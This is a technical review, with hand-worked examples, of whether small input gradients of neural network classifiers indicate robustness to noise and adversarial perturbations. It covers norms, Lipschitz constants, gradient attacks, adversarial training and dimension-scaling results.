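# Derivative size as a proxy for the robustness of neural networks to small input perturbations

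## Networks, perturbations and derivatives: the terms needed

A neural network for classification takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and returns a score for each possible label. The derivative of those scores with respect to the input measures how fast they change as the input starts to change. Researchers have often treated a small derivative as a sign of *robustness*, meaning that the network should keep its answer when a sensor adds a little noise or someone slightly alters the input on purpose. But a derivative is calculated at one input and describes only vanishingly small changes to it. An actual change, called a *perturbation*, has a length and a direction, and estimating its effect from the derivative requires assumptions that may not hold.

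The inference from small derivatives to robustness is older than the problem people now mostly apply it to. Drucker and Le Cun (1991), in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, added a term to the usual training error that depends on the derivatives of the output with respect to the input. They wanted this method, which they called double backpropagation, to improve accuracy on new characters. Rifai, Muller and colleagues (2011), in *Learning invariant features through local space contraction*, put a similar penalty on autoencoders, which are networks that learn to reconstruct their input from an internal code. They expected low derivatives to keep the code stable under tiny changes, and wrote that robustness, flatness, invariance and contraction "all point to the same notion". Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*,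 then used an optimizer to search for the smallest change that would make an image classifier err. They found such changes, hardly visible to a person, for every image they tried, and called the altered images *adversarial examples*. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, credits Biggio and colleagues with independently finding a similar method in 2013, and notes that others had demonstrated adversarial examples against linear spam filters in 2004. After 2013 the old penalty looked like a possible defence. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, showed that for small enough perturbations, double backpropagation amounts to training on adversarially perturbed inputs.

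### A network small enough to compute by hand

A classifier is a function from an input vector x to one number per class. These numbers are the *logits*, and the classifier picks the class with the largest. Take a network with two inputs, two classes and two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)  and  h₂ = max(0, 2x₂ − x₁),

with logits z₁ = h₁ and z₂ = h₂. At the input (1, 0.8) the logits are 1.2 and 0.6, so the network picks class 1. The *margin*, the logit of the predicted class minus the next highest, is 0.6, and the decision changes when it reaches zero.

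The *softmax* function turns logits into positive numbers that sum to one, by the rule pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Here it gives about 0.65 and 0.35. Training usually minimises the *cross-entropy loss*, which is −log p for the correct class. If class 1 is correct, the loss at this input is 0.44.

The *Jacobian* is the matrix of derivatives of all outputs with respect to all input coordinates. For the logits at (1, 0.8), its rows are (2, −1) and (−1, 2), so raising x₁ by a tiny amount t raises the first logit by 2t and lowers the second by t. An *input gradient* is the vector of derivatives of a single number with respect to the input coordinates, and it depends on which number is chosen. The gradient of the margin is (3, −3). The gradient of the loss is the same vector multiplied by −p₂, or about (−1.06, 1.06).

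Multiplying both logits by ten leaves the decision at every input unchanged, so the classifier is exactly as robust as before. The margin gradient, however, grows tenfold to (30, −30), while the loss gradient shrinks to about (−0.07, 0.07) because p₂ has dropped to 0.0025. Reporting only that "the gradient is small" is therefore not very informative. The ratio of the margin to the size of its gradient stays the same under this rescaling, since both grow by the same factor.

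The function max(0, y) in the hidden units is the *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU. Its slope is 1 for positive y and 0 for negative y, and it has no derivative at zero. A network of linear layers and ReLUs is piecewise linear, so its Jacobian is constant within a region of inputs and jumps where a unit switches on or off. At (1, 0.4), for instance, the second unit receives −0.2 and is off, so the second row of the Jacobian is (0, 0) and the margin gradient is (2, −1). A small enough perturbation does not change the second logit, but that logit starts to increase as soon as x₂ passes 0.5.

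Smooth activations, such as the sigmoid 1/(1 + exp(−y)) or the softplus log(1 + exp(y)), have a derivative everywhere, and it changes gradually. *Curvature* is how fast the derivative changes as the input moves. In a ReLU network, curvature is zero inside each region, and the derivative changes only at the boundaries, where units switch on or off. The sigmoid, though smooth, is nearly flat at both ends and steepest in the middle, where its slope is 1/4. Rifai and colleagues point out that training can therefore shrink the derivatives of a sigmoid network just by pushing its units toward those ends.

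### Measuring a perturbation, and a derivative to match

A norm measures the length of a perturbation δ. Three norms are common: the l∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any coordinate, the l2 norm is Euclidean length, and the l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. The *perturbation radius* ε is the largest length allowed, and it means little unless the norm is specified. For example, changing each of the 784 pixels of a small image by 0.1 gives a perturbation of length 0.1 in l∞, 2.8 in l2 and 78.4 in l1.

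*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a practical reason for using l∞. Digital images often store 8 bits per pixel and discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range, so there is no good reason for a classifier to treat two images differently when no pixel differs by more than that. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues leave open whether any of these norms matches what a person would notice, which they consider a project in its own right.

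Each norm on perturbations has a corresponding *dual norm* for gradients. The dual norm of a gradient is the largest first-order change that a perturbation of length 1 can cause. The l2 norm is its own dual, while l∞ and l1 are duals of each other. When the l∞ norm of the perturbation is limited to ε, an adversary can move every coordinate by the full ε in whichever direction does damage. The effects add up in absolute value, so the largest first-order change is ε times the l1 norm of the gradient. The table applies this to the margin gradient (3, −3) and the perturbation (−0.1, 0.1).

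| Norm for the perturbation | Length of (−0.1, 0.1) | Dual norm for the gradient | Size of (3, −3) in that norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ | 0.1 | l1 | 6 |
| l2 | 0.141 | l2 | 4.24 |
| l1 | 0.2 | l∞ | 3 |

In every row the two numbers multiply to 0.6, the whole margin at (1, 0.8). At the perturbed input, (0.9, 0.9), both logits are indeed 0.9.

A Jacobian is a matrix, so measuring its size requires a matrix norm. The *Frobenius norm* is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The *spectral norm* is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector in l2 length. For example, the matrix with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2) has a Frobenius norm of √10, or about 3.16, and a spectral norm of 3. It stretches a step in the direction (1, −1) by a factor of 3 but leaves the length of a step in the direction (1, 1) unchanged. The spectral norm is thus the worst-case response to a step of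 length 1, while the Frobenius norm determines the average response to random noise. For a step of length 1 in a random direction, the average squared response is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the number of inputs, here 10/2 = 5, so the typical response is about 2.24.

### Slopes between points

Each of these numbers describes a single input. A *Lipschitz constant* describes a set of inputs. It is the largest ratio of output change to input change between any two points in the set, and it is global if the set contains all possible inputs. In *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) use the name for any number k such that an input change of ε moves the output by at most kε, and call the smallest such number the minimal Lipschitz constant. This distinction matters because the constants computed for real networks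 are often upper bounds well above the minimum. A ReLU has constant 1. In the little network, the hidden units have four on-off patterns, whose Jacobians have spectral norms 3, 2.24, 2.24 and 0, so the global constant of its logits in l2 is 3.

A local Lipschitz constant restricts the comparison to a region, but papers define it differently. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, allow any two points in the region. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) fixes one point at the nominal input and varies only the other. For example, suppose a single ReLU has a nominal input of −0.2 and its input can range from −0.6 to 0.4. The derivative at −0.2 is 0. The largest ratio of output change to input change is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, if one point is fixed at −0.2, and 1 if both points can vary. In this report,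 "local Lipschitz constant" without qualification means the version in which both points can vary.

### What "robust" can mean

*A.I. Robustness* (2022), a survey of the field, concluded that robustness is "ill-defined". The term covers at least three requirements, and a network can meet some of them but not others.

Robustness can mean three things. The first is that the output changes little under random noise, such as noise from a cheap camera. The second is that the decision stays the same under the worst perturbation within a given radius, which matters when someone may attack the system. The third is good accuracy on new data, which is more often called generalization. Szegedy and colleagues measured all three on one small sigmoid network trained on 30,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. The network misread 2% of the test digits. It misread 2.2% when they added Gaussian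 noise with a standard deviation of 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 100% when they added changes of about the same average size, 0.062, that they had optimized against that network.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, express the first two demands as distances. For random noise, they measure how far the input must move along a randomly drawn direction, forwards or backwards, before the label changes. For the worst case, they take the shortest such distance in any direction. The two distances can differ greatly even in two dimensions. In the little network, starting from (1, 0.8), raising both inputs by the same amount leaves the margin at 0.6, however large the amount, but a step of length 0.141 in the direction (−1, 1) reduces it to zero.

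A network can also keep the same label under perturbation and still be wrong. One that labels every image "cat" has a zero Jacobian, and no perturbation changes its prediction, but it is useless. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, therefore measure separately how often the classifier is correct on corrupted images and how often its prediction stays the same when an image changes slightly. Both measures are averages, and they contrast them with adversarial robustness, which is a worst case. Their formula places the minimum over perturbations outside the probability, which, read literally, means a single perturbation for the whole data distribution. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the worst case inside the average, so that each input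 gets its own perturbation. This harder test is the basis for *robust accuracy*, the share of inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and radius.

The term "robustness" has no settled meaning. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework treats "robustness or generalizability" as one property, the ability to maintain performance "under a variety of circumstances". *Robust Processing and Learning* (2026) maintains that the two are distinct. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) separates deliberate manipulation from changes caused by factors such as weather, lighting and compression. For derivatives, the size and direction of the change are what matter, so this distinction by intent does not quite fit. The derivative at a clear photograph describes the kind of change made by faint sensor noise, but it has little bearing on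 fog, which can alter most of the pixels by a large amount.

### Attacks, adversarial training and certificates

It is impossible to try every perturbation within a radius, so researchers search for damaging ones, mostly by following the input gradient of the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), which takes one step that changes every coordinate by ε in the direction that raises the loss to first order. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes many smaller gradient steps and, after each one, moves the input back within the permitted radius if it has left. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced *AutoAttack*, which combines two self-tuning versions of PGD with two attacks of other kinds and has no settings for the user to tune.

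*Adversarial training* uses such attacks during training. Each step perturbs the inputs to raise the loss, keeps their correct labels, and adjusts the network to lower the loss on the perturbed inputs. Mądry and colleagues write this as minimizing, over the network's parameters, the average over the data of the maximum loss within the radius. In an early experiment, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on MNIST with an equal mixture of ordinary and FGSM losses. Its error on FGSM examples was 17.9%, against 89.4% for the same kind of network without adversarial training. A stronger attack than FGSM may cause more errors in the adversarially trained network.

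The same caution applies to robust accuracy in general. A failed attack does not prove that no adversarial perturbation exists, so measured robust accuracy can be too high but not too low. Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 published models. All but one had lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10 percentage points. A common cause of such overestimates is *gradient masking*, in which gradients are too small, noisy or misdirected to reveal adversarial perturbations that exist.

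A *certificate* is a proof that no perturbation within a given radius changes the decision at a given input, so it can only underestimate the distance to the nearest change of decision. Huster and colleagues obtain one by checking that the margin exceeds the radius times a Lipschitz constant for the difference between the two logits. In the little network that constant is 4.24 in l2. At (1, 0.4) the margin is 1.6, which certifies a radius of 1.6/4.24, or about 0.38. The nearest tie is at (0.7, 0.7), about 0.42 away. Dividing the margin by the slope at (1, 0.4), which is 2.24, would overestimate the safe distance as 0.72.

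## How a small derivative is supposed to limit the change in output

In the little network, dividing the margin by the size of its gradient gives the right distance to the nearest tie at (1, 0.8), but at (1, 0.4) it gives 0.72 when the true distance is 0.42. Both calculations treat the network as linear near the input, then work out how far the worst perturbation could push its output. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues observed that researchers seldom explained the approximations behind this reasoning, let alone tested them, and set out to do both.

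### The first-order argument

Fix an input x and its correct label. Write L(x) for the loss there and g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. If the loss is differentiable at x, Taylor's theorem gives

L(x + δ) = L(x) + g·δ + r(δ),

where g·δ is the sum of the products gᵢδᵢ, and the remainder r(δ) becomes negligible next to the length of δ as δ shrinks. The first-order argument drops the remainder. The rest is linear in δ, which makes finding the worst perturbation easy: choose δ to make g·δ as large as possible while keeping its length within ε.

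The δ that raises the loss most depends on the norm used to limit its size. Under an l2 limit, g·δ is the product of the lengths of g and δ and the cosine of the angle between them, so δ should point along g, and the loss rises by ε times the l2 norm of g. Under an l1 limit, δ should change only the coordinate whose derivative is largest in absolute value. Under an l∞ limit, the best choice is the FGSM step, which raises the loss by ε times the l1 norm of g. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove in one lemma that, to first order, the worst perturbation of size ε under any of these norms raises the loss by ε times the dual norm of g.

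The lemma provides stronger evidence that a network is fragile than that it is robust. When the dual norm is large, the loss increases steeply for small enough ε, and the proof gives the perturbation that causes the increase. A small dual norm rules out only a large first-order increase in the loss.

The lemma concerns *adversarial damage*, which the paper defines as the average rise in loss under attack. But people who ask about robustness usually care about *adversarial vulnerability*, which it defines as the probability that some perturbation within the radius changes the classifier's decision. Loss and error rate can move in opposite directions. In some of the paper's own training runs, the error rate on test images kept falling throughout training, while the cross-entropy loss on the same images began to rise after 40 or 50 passes through the training data.

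Getting from "the gradient is small" to "small perturbations will not change the decision" therefore takes several assumptions:

- The linear approximation holds over the whole perturbation, out to length ε.
- The norm fits the threat. With d inputs, the l1 norm of a gradient can be up to √d times its l2 norm, so a gradient that looks harmless in l2 may leave a network exposed to an adversary who can change every pixel slightly.
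- The inputs at which someone measured the gradient are representative of the inputs that matter.
- The change in output is small compared with the margin.

The last assumption is the easiest to check, because the margin takes no more than a single run of the network to compute.

### Judging the gradient against the margin

Multiplying the little network's logits by ten shrank its loss gradient without changing any decision. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues make a similar remark about rescaling a network's weights. The loss gradient shrinks because the gradient of cross-entropy is, up to sign, a weighted sum over the wrong classes. Each term is the difference between the gradients of the correct class's logit and the wrong class's logit, weighted by the probability the network assigns to the wrong class. A very confident network therefore tends to have a small loss gradient even when its logits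 change quickly.

The effect on the first-order prediction can be large. The table gives the numbers at (1, 0.8) for perturbations of up to 0.1 in l∞, with class 1 as the correct class.

| | Logits divided by 10 | Original logits | Logits multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.06 | 0.6 | 6 |
| l1 norm of the margin gradient | 0.6 | 6 | 60 |
| Margin divided by that norm | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
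| l1 norm of the loss gradient | 0.29 | 2.13 | 0.15 |
| Predicted rise in loss | 0.029 | 0.213 | 0.015 |
| Actual largest rise in loss | 0.030 | 0.256 | 0.691 |

All three networks are equally robust. In each of them, the perturbation (−0.1, 0.1) produces a tie, and no smaller l∞ perturbation does. Judged by the loss gradient alone, however, the middle network would seem to be the fragile one. For the network on the right, the rise in loss predicted from the gradient is too low by a factor of more than 45. Its logits are exactly linear over the whole perturbation, so the error comes entirely from the softmax and the logarithm. With two classes, the loss is log(1 + exp(−m)) for a margin m, and this curve is nearly flat at m = 6 but much steeper near zero.

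*Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) derives an estimate of the distance to the decision boundary by dividing the margin by the dual norm of its gradient. Suppose the predicted class's score exceeds a rival's by a margin m, and let v be the gradient of that margin with respect to the input. In the linear approximation, a perturbation δ produces a tie when v·δ = −m. Since the absolute value of v·δ is at most the length of δ times the dual norm of v, δ must have length at least m divided by the dual norm of v. A perturbation of exactly that length produces a tie if it points in the right direction. For a linear classifier, the estimate is exact.

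*Measuring Generalization with Optimal Transport* (2021) calls the ratio the *gradient-normalized margin* and takes the rival to be the class with the next highest logit. With more than two classes, another rival may have a smaller ratio. If the runner-up trails by 1 and the gradient of the lead over it has norm 1, its estimated distance is 1. If the third-place class trails by 2 but the corresponding gradient has norm 10, its estimated distance is only 0.2. It is therefore safer to calculate the ratio for every rival and take the smallest. Elsayed and colleagues used all nine rivals on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. On ImageNet, which has many more classes, they used only one rival because adding more increased the computation without improving performance.

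They also turned the ratio into a training loss that penalizes a network when the estimated distance falls short of a target. Under adversarial attack, the resulting networks outperformed those trained with the usual methods by up to 21% on MNIST, 14% on CIFAR-10 and 11% on ImageNet. These gains are encouraging, but they don't cleanly test the ratio at the input, because the versions that performed best also enforced the margin at the hidden layers and did better than those that enforced it at the input alone.

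The ratio still depends on the linear approximation, and *Neural Expansion* (2026) gives the term that the approximation omits. Along a fixed direction, the exact distance to a tie is the lead plus a correction, divided by the rate at which the lead shrinks at the starting point. The correction is the amount by which the logits depart from their linear predictions. At (1, 0.4) in the little network, the lead is 1.6 and shrinks at a rate of 2.12 per unit of distance in the direction of the nearest tie, so the linear approximation puts the tie 0.75 away. On the way there, the second hidden unit switches on and adds 0.7 to the rival's logit. The correction is therefore −0.7, and the exact distance is (1.6 − 0.7)/2.12, or 0.42.

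One remedy is to linearize again after each step. The survey *Recent Advances in Large Margin Learning* (2021) describes this as the approach of an attack called DeepFool, which can give more accurate distances but requires more computation. Another remedy is to replace the gradient at x with the largest gradient anywhere within the radius. According to Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, Hein and Andriushchenko proved in 2017 that this turns the estimate into a guaranteed minimum distance, though it requires bounding the gradient over the whole region.

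### What counts as small when there are many inputs

A photograph can have hundreds of thousands of inputs, so small changes to all of them can add up to a large change in the output even when the derivative for each input is small. Goodfellow and colleagues made this central to their explanation of adversarial examples. In a linear model with n weights of average magnitude m, changing every input by ε in the harmful direction moves the output by εmn. The total effect therefore grows with n even if the limit on each input stays the same. With an average weight magnitude of 0.01 and a change of 0.1 per input, the output can shift by 0.78 for an MNIST digit with 784 pixels, and by about 150 for a 224 × 224 colour image with 150,528 inputs.

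"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tests FGSM on a logistic regression model, which is a linear function followed by a sigmoid, trained to tell MNIST 3s from 7s. For this model, FGSM finds exactly the most damaging perturbation within the l∞ limit. The model's error rose from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel was allowed to change by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper justifies this large change on the grounds that MNIST pixels are essentially either ink or no ink and people can still read the altered digits.

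"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" then argues that ordinary deep networks behave similarly, because designers favour nearly linear components that are easy to train. As evidence, it reports that FGSM also works on nonlinear networks. With ε = 0.1 on preprocessed CIFAR-10 images, FGSM caused a convolutional network (one that applies the same small filters across the whole image) to misclassify 87.15% of the test set, with an average probability of 96.6% on the wrong labels. This result fits the linear explanation but does not establish it, because a single large step can succeed if the gradient points in a harmful direction, even when the network is not close to linear along that step.

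The prediction that the effect grows in proportion to n is also too strong. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues noticed that it doesn't account for weight initialization. The usual schemes give a neuron smaller weights when it has more inputs, so that signals keep roughly the same strength from layer to layer. For example, in a linear neuron with d inputs and random weights of variance 1/d, a typical weight has magnitude about 1/√d. The largest first-order change is ε times the sum of the d weight magnitudes, so it grows like ε√d.

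Suppose that the inputs have variance 1, the weights are Gaussian, and the neuron's output is typically about 1 in size. If the adversary changes every input by 0.01, the output can move by 0.44 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 inputs, and by 3.5, several times its typical value, for an image of 256 by 256 pixels, which has 196,608 inputs.

The same paper proves that this square-root growth also holds for deep ReLU networks at initialization. The proof assumes that each ReLU blocks half of its inputs independently of the weights, and that the weights are uncorrelated with mean zero and variance 2 divided by the number of inputs to the neuron. The derivative of a logit with respect to one pixel is the sum, over all active paths from that pixel to the logit, of the product of the weights along the path. These products are uncorrelated across paths, so the expected square of the sum is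 the sum of the expected squares. Each step along a path contributes a factor of 2 divided by the number of inputs for the weight, and a factor of 1/2 for the chance that the ReLU is active. When multiplied by the number of paths, these factors cancel at every layer except the input, so the expected square of the derivative is 1/d. A typical derivative with respect to a single pixel is therefore about 1/√d, whatever the depth and width of the network.

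This result covers convolutional networks and fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer, but not networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Average pooling, which replaces a block of neighbouring values with their mean, weakens the effect because its fixed weights are smaller than the random weights assumed in the theorem. In experiments on CIFAR-10, networks trained with average pooling were more robust than networks without it, but less so than the theory predicted. Their gradients were about ten times larger after training than at initialization.

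The l2 norm of a logit's gradient does not depend on d in these networks, so two untrained networks, one for small images and one for large, have about the same norm. The network for large images is still less robust to a fixed change per pixel, because the l2 length of such a change is proportional to √d. For the worst first-order effect of this change to stay constant as images grow, the average derivative per pixel has to fall like 1/d, but with the usual initialization it falls only like 1/√d. Starting with smaller weights does not solve the problem, because in a deep network it weakens the signal until training fails, and rescaling the weights does not change the decisions in any case.

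### Random networks and the distance to a sign flip

These dimension theorems give the size of the gradient, but do not prove that following it changes a decision. Other work proves this for networks with random weights and a single output whose sign is the decision.

A linear function f(x) = w·x illustrates the idea. If w has random entries of variance 1/d, its length is about 1. If x has length √d, the positive and negative terms of w·x mostly cancel, and the sum is typically about 1. The gradient is w, so the distance to a sign flip is |f(x)| divided by the length of w, which is also about 1. The required perturbation is therefore about √d times shorter than the input, or about 0.26% of the input's length for an image with 150,528 input values. The function is fragile, even though a gradient of length 1 is not unusual, because cancellation keeps its output small, while the terms added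 by a perturbation along the gradient all have the same sign.

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues extended this to nonlinear networks with one hidden layer in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021). They proved that, with high probability, the output is at most about 1 in size, the length of the gradient is at least some constant, and the gradient hardly changes over a large enough ball around the input. A step of constant length along the gradient, in the direction that moves the output toward zero, is then enough to flip the output's sign. The theorem holds for ReLU and for smooth activations as long as the hidden layer is not exponentially wide. They also tested ReLU networks numerically, using 100 random networks of each size and 100 random inputs for each network. With one hidden layer, once the input dimension and the width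 both exceeded 50, a single gradient step could flip the sign for every input. The length of the gradient stayed roughly constant as the networks grew.

In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021), Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri extended the result to any fixed number of layers, provided that no layer is too narrow compared with the widest. Their condition is that the length of the gradient times the length of the input must be much larger than the output, and rescaling the network does not affect it. They also show that the result requires some limit on depth. They give an example of an extremely deep network, with at least d³ layers, whose output is nearly the same for all inputs of length 1. This rules out adversarial examples among those inputs, but it also makes the network useless as a classifier.

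Later work removed some of the remaining restrictions. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, dropped the upper limit on width. They also needed less linearity than the earlier proofs, because the function has to be nearly linear only along the gradient and can be less regular in other directions. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that one gradient step of about the same relative length works for random convolutional networks with smooth activations and a fixed number of layers. They also explain that a much shorter perturbation should not be expected to work in general, because for a random linear classifier, w·x is unlikely to be much smaller than its typical size, so the boundary is unlikely to be much closer.

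All of these theorems are about untrained networks. Training changes the weights, makes them depend on one another, and usually widens the margins on the training data. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay close enough to linear for the same argument to apply. Montanari and Wu mention a result for trained two-layer ReLU networks, but it requires the number of training examples to be no more than about √d, or 55 images for inputs the size of CIFAR-10's. The evidence for networks trained under realistic conditions therefore has to come from experiments.

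### Tests on trained networks

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained many convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, all with the same design of six convolutional layers followed by a linear layer. They varied the training method and its strength. Some runs penalized the l1 or l2 norm of the loss gradient, others penalized differences between logit gradients, and others trained on adversarial perturbations found in one step or by PGD. For each network, they measured the average norm of the loss gradient and the share of inputs whose label an attack could change.

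When they plotted vulnerability against average gradient size, the networks fell close to a single curve, largely regardless of training method, and those with larger gradients were more vulnerable. Other attacks, including DeepFool, changed the measured level of vulnerability but not the shape of the relation. Using the l1 or l2 norm of the gradient also made little difference, because the two were almost exactly proportional across the networks. They concluded that much of adversarial vulnerability is a first-order effect.

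This is good evidence that average gradient size can rank networks of the same design, trained on the same data, by their vulnerability to very small perturbations. It doesn't show that a given gradient norm indicates the same vulnerability in every network. The networks in the comparison probably had logits on similar scales, since they all learned the same task with the same kind of loss. Multiplying one network's logits by ten would move it off the curve, because its gradient norm would change but its vulnerability would not.

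The attack was also very small, changing each pixel by at most 0.5% of its range, or slightly more than one step on the 255-step scale of an ordinary digital image. Goodfellow and colleagues had allowed 25% on MNIST. The smaller limit makes sense for studying invisible perturbations, but it also favours the first-order argument, which should work best for the smallest changes.

An experiment on the effect of dimension used CIFAR-10 images enlarged from 32 pixels on a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels. Copying adds inputs but no information, so the classification task gets no harder. A separate network was trained for each combination of image size and PGD training strength. The networks all had the same number of parameters, and their filters were spread out to cover similar parts of the picture. Accuracy did not depend on image size, but the average l1 norm of the gradient grew in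 proportion to √d, as the theorem predicts for untrained networks, and vulnerability grew with it. Stronger PGD training reduced this growth and eventually stopped it, at about the point where accuracy began to fall.

The attacks in these tests were smaller still, at 0.08% of the pixel range. That is a fifth of one step on the 255-step scale, so saving the altered image in an ordinary 8-bit format would erase the perturbation. Even at this size, the first-order prediction was off in absolute terms. For the largest images, the gradient norm was on average only half as large at the original inputs as in their surroundings, and the loss under attack rose by correspondingly more than the lemma predicts. The gradient norm did track the damage steadily over the course of training, so it worked in these experiments as a relative measure, though it would have been a poor basis for calculating how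 much damage to expect.

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, avoided artificially copied pixels by shrinking high-resolution images to between 64 and 400 pixels on a side. They trained 192 networks on photographs of seeds, photographs of food, and AI-generated images, where the task was to identify the generator. For each network, they found the mean squared change per pixel at which an attack succeeded on 90% of the images that the network had classified correctly. For the most robust network at each resolution, this change fell between the lowest and highest resolutions by a factor of about 6 for food and more than 20 for the AI-generated images.

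The random-network theorems suggest a factor of 39 for comparison, because the mean squared change per pixel would fall in proportion to the number of pixels if the l2 distance to the boundary stayed constant as images grew. The most robust networks did better than that. Among undefended networks on the same two datasets, the factor ranged from about 6.5 to about 130, so the direction of the trend agrees with the theory, but its size varies widely with the network and the task.

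The trend alone also doesn't show that gradients are the cause. Some mathematicians have argued that high-dimensional geometry makes adversarial examples inevitable for any classifier if the data are spread widely enough through the input space. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues doubted that images meet this condition and looked for the fault in the classifiers instead. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that the share of the space each class of images occupies shrinks at least exponentially as resolution increases, so the inevitability theorems imply nothing about these images. This rules out the geometric explanation in its simplest form. But their experiments measured the size of successful perturbations, not of gradients, and leave open whether the cause lies in the networks' architecture or in how the geometry interacts with the data.

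## Random noise and the worst direction

The attacks in those experiments searched for a harmful direction in which to perturb the input. Sensor noise has no preferred direction, and a network can withstand much more of it than of a well-chosen perturbation before its decision changes. To first order, the size of this gap depends on the Frobenius and spectral norms of the Jacobian.

### Two norms of one matrix

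Let J be the Jacobian of a network with d inputs and k outputs, and suppose the network is linear over the perturbation, so that a perturbation δ changes the outputs by Jδ. Now add independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance s² to every input. Output i changes by the sum of the products Jᵢⱼδⱼ. Because the noise terms are independent, the cross terms average to zero, and the mean squared change in output i is s² times the sum of the squared entries in row i. Adding up the rows gives

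average of ‖Jδ‖² = s² ‖J‖F²,

where ‖J‖F is the Frobenius norm. The worst perturbation of l2 length r changes the outputs by r‖J‖₂, where ‖J‖₂ is the spectral norm.

A fair comparison gives both perturbations the same length. When the input dimension d is large, the noise nearly always has a length close to s√d, so the comparison uses r = s√d. The typical response to noise is then r‖J‖F/√d, and the worst response, r‖J‖₂, is larger by a factor of √d ‖J‖₂/‖J‖F.

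This factor depends on the singular values of J, the amounts by which it stretches vectors along its principal directions. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, and the squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squares of all of them. Since J has at most k nonzero singular values, the Frobenius norm is at least the spectral norm and at most √k times as large. The factor therefore lies between √(d/k) and √d. For a CIFAR-10 network with 3,072 inputs and ten logits, it is between 17.5 and 55. In the small network with two inputs, it is only 1.34 at (1, 0.8), so two-dimensional pictures understate the problem.

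The Frobenius norm measures robustness to random noise, but a small enough Frobenius norm also limits the worst case, because the spectral norm is never larger. If the Frobenius norm is 0.1, no perturbation of length 1 can change the outputs by more than 0.1 in the linear approximation. A weak response to random noise doesn't show that the norm is small, because the typical response depends on the norm divided by √d. The norm can also be large when each entry of J is small.

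### A linear classifier with 3,072 inputs

A linear classifier for CIFAR-10 images could have weights that are all either 1/√3072 or −1/√3072 (about ±0.018). Its gradient is the weight vector, which has length 1. Changing a single input value by 8/255, a common limit in attacks on CIFAR-10 networks, moves the score by less than 0.0006.

If every input changes by 8/255 with a random sign, most of the effects cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.03. If each change instead has the same sign as its weight, the perturbation has the same length in every Lp norm, but all the effects add up and the score moves by (8/255) × √3072, or about 1.74.

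Suppose the score for some image is 0.5 above the threshold. An adversary can change the decision by moving each input by a little over 2/255. Moving each input up or down at random by 8/255 has less than one chance in 10⁵⁵ of changing the decision, so no feasible number of trials would find a failure.

The tester can learn much more from the same trials by recording how far the score moves, instead of only whether the label changes. Dividing the typical movement by 8/255 gives an estimate of the gradient's length, accurate to within about 5% with 200 trials. Multiplying that length by √3072 and by the change per input gives an upper limit on the worst change in the score. This classifier reaches that limit because its weights are all the same size.

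### The square-root gap

In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) proved that a gap proportional to √d holds for linear classifiers in general. For each input, they compared the length of the shortest perturbation that changes the label with the greatest length at which random perturbations change it at no more than a chosen rate.

They illustrated the difference with square images that contain a single line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. Every pixel is also brighter by a small amount a in the vertical-line images and darker by a in the horizontal-line images. A linear classifier that adds up the pixels, divides by √d and compares the result with 1 makes no mistakes, but it relies on brightness and ignores the line's orientation.

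For a vertical line in a 28 × 28 image with a = 0.0036, darkening every pixel by 0.0036 produces a tie. This perturbation has length 0.1, compared with 5.3 for the line itself. A random perturbation must have length about 1.2 to change the label 1% of the time. The gradient has length 1 whatever the value of a, so a smaller a shrinks the margin and makes the classifier more fragile without changing its derivative.

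In their 2016 paper, Fawzi and colleagues extended the result to nonlinear classifiers with nearly flat decision boundaries. Moving in a random direction, one typically reaches the boundary only after about √d times the shortest distance, so the boundary has to stay nearly flat over that length. For random directions, their theorem applies when the boundary's radius of curvature is at least 5d times the shortest distance, which is more than 15,000 times for CIFAR-10. This condition is demanding, but it is sufficient, not necessary, and their estimates were accurate for the deep image classifiers they tested.

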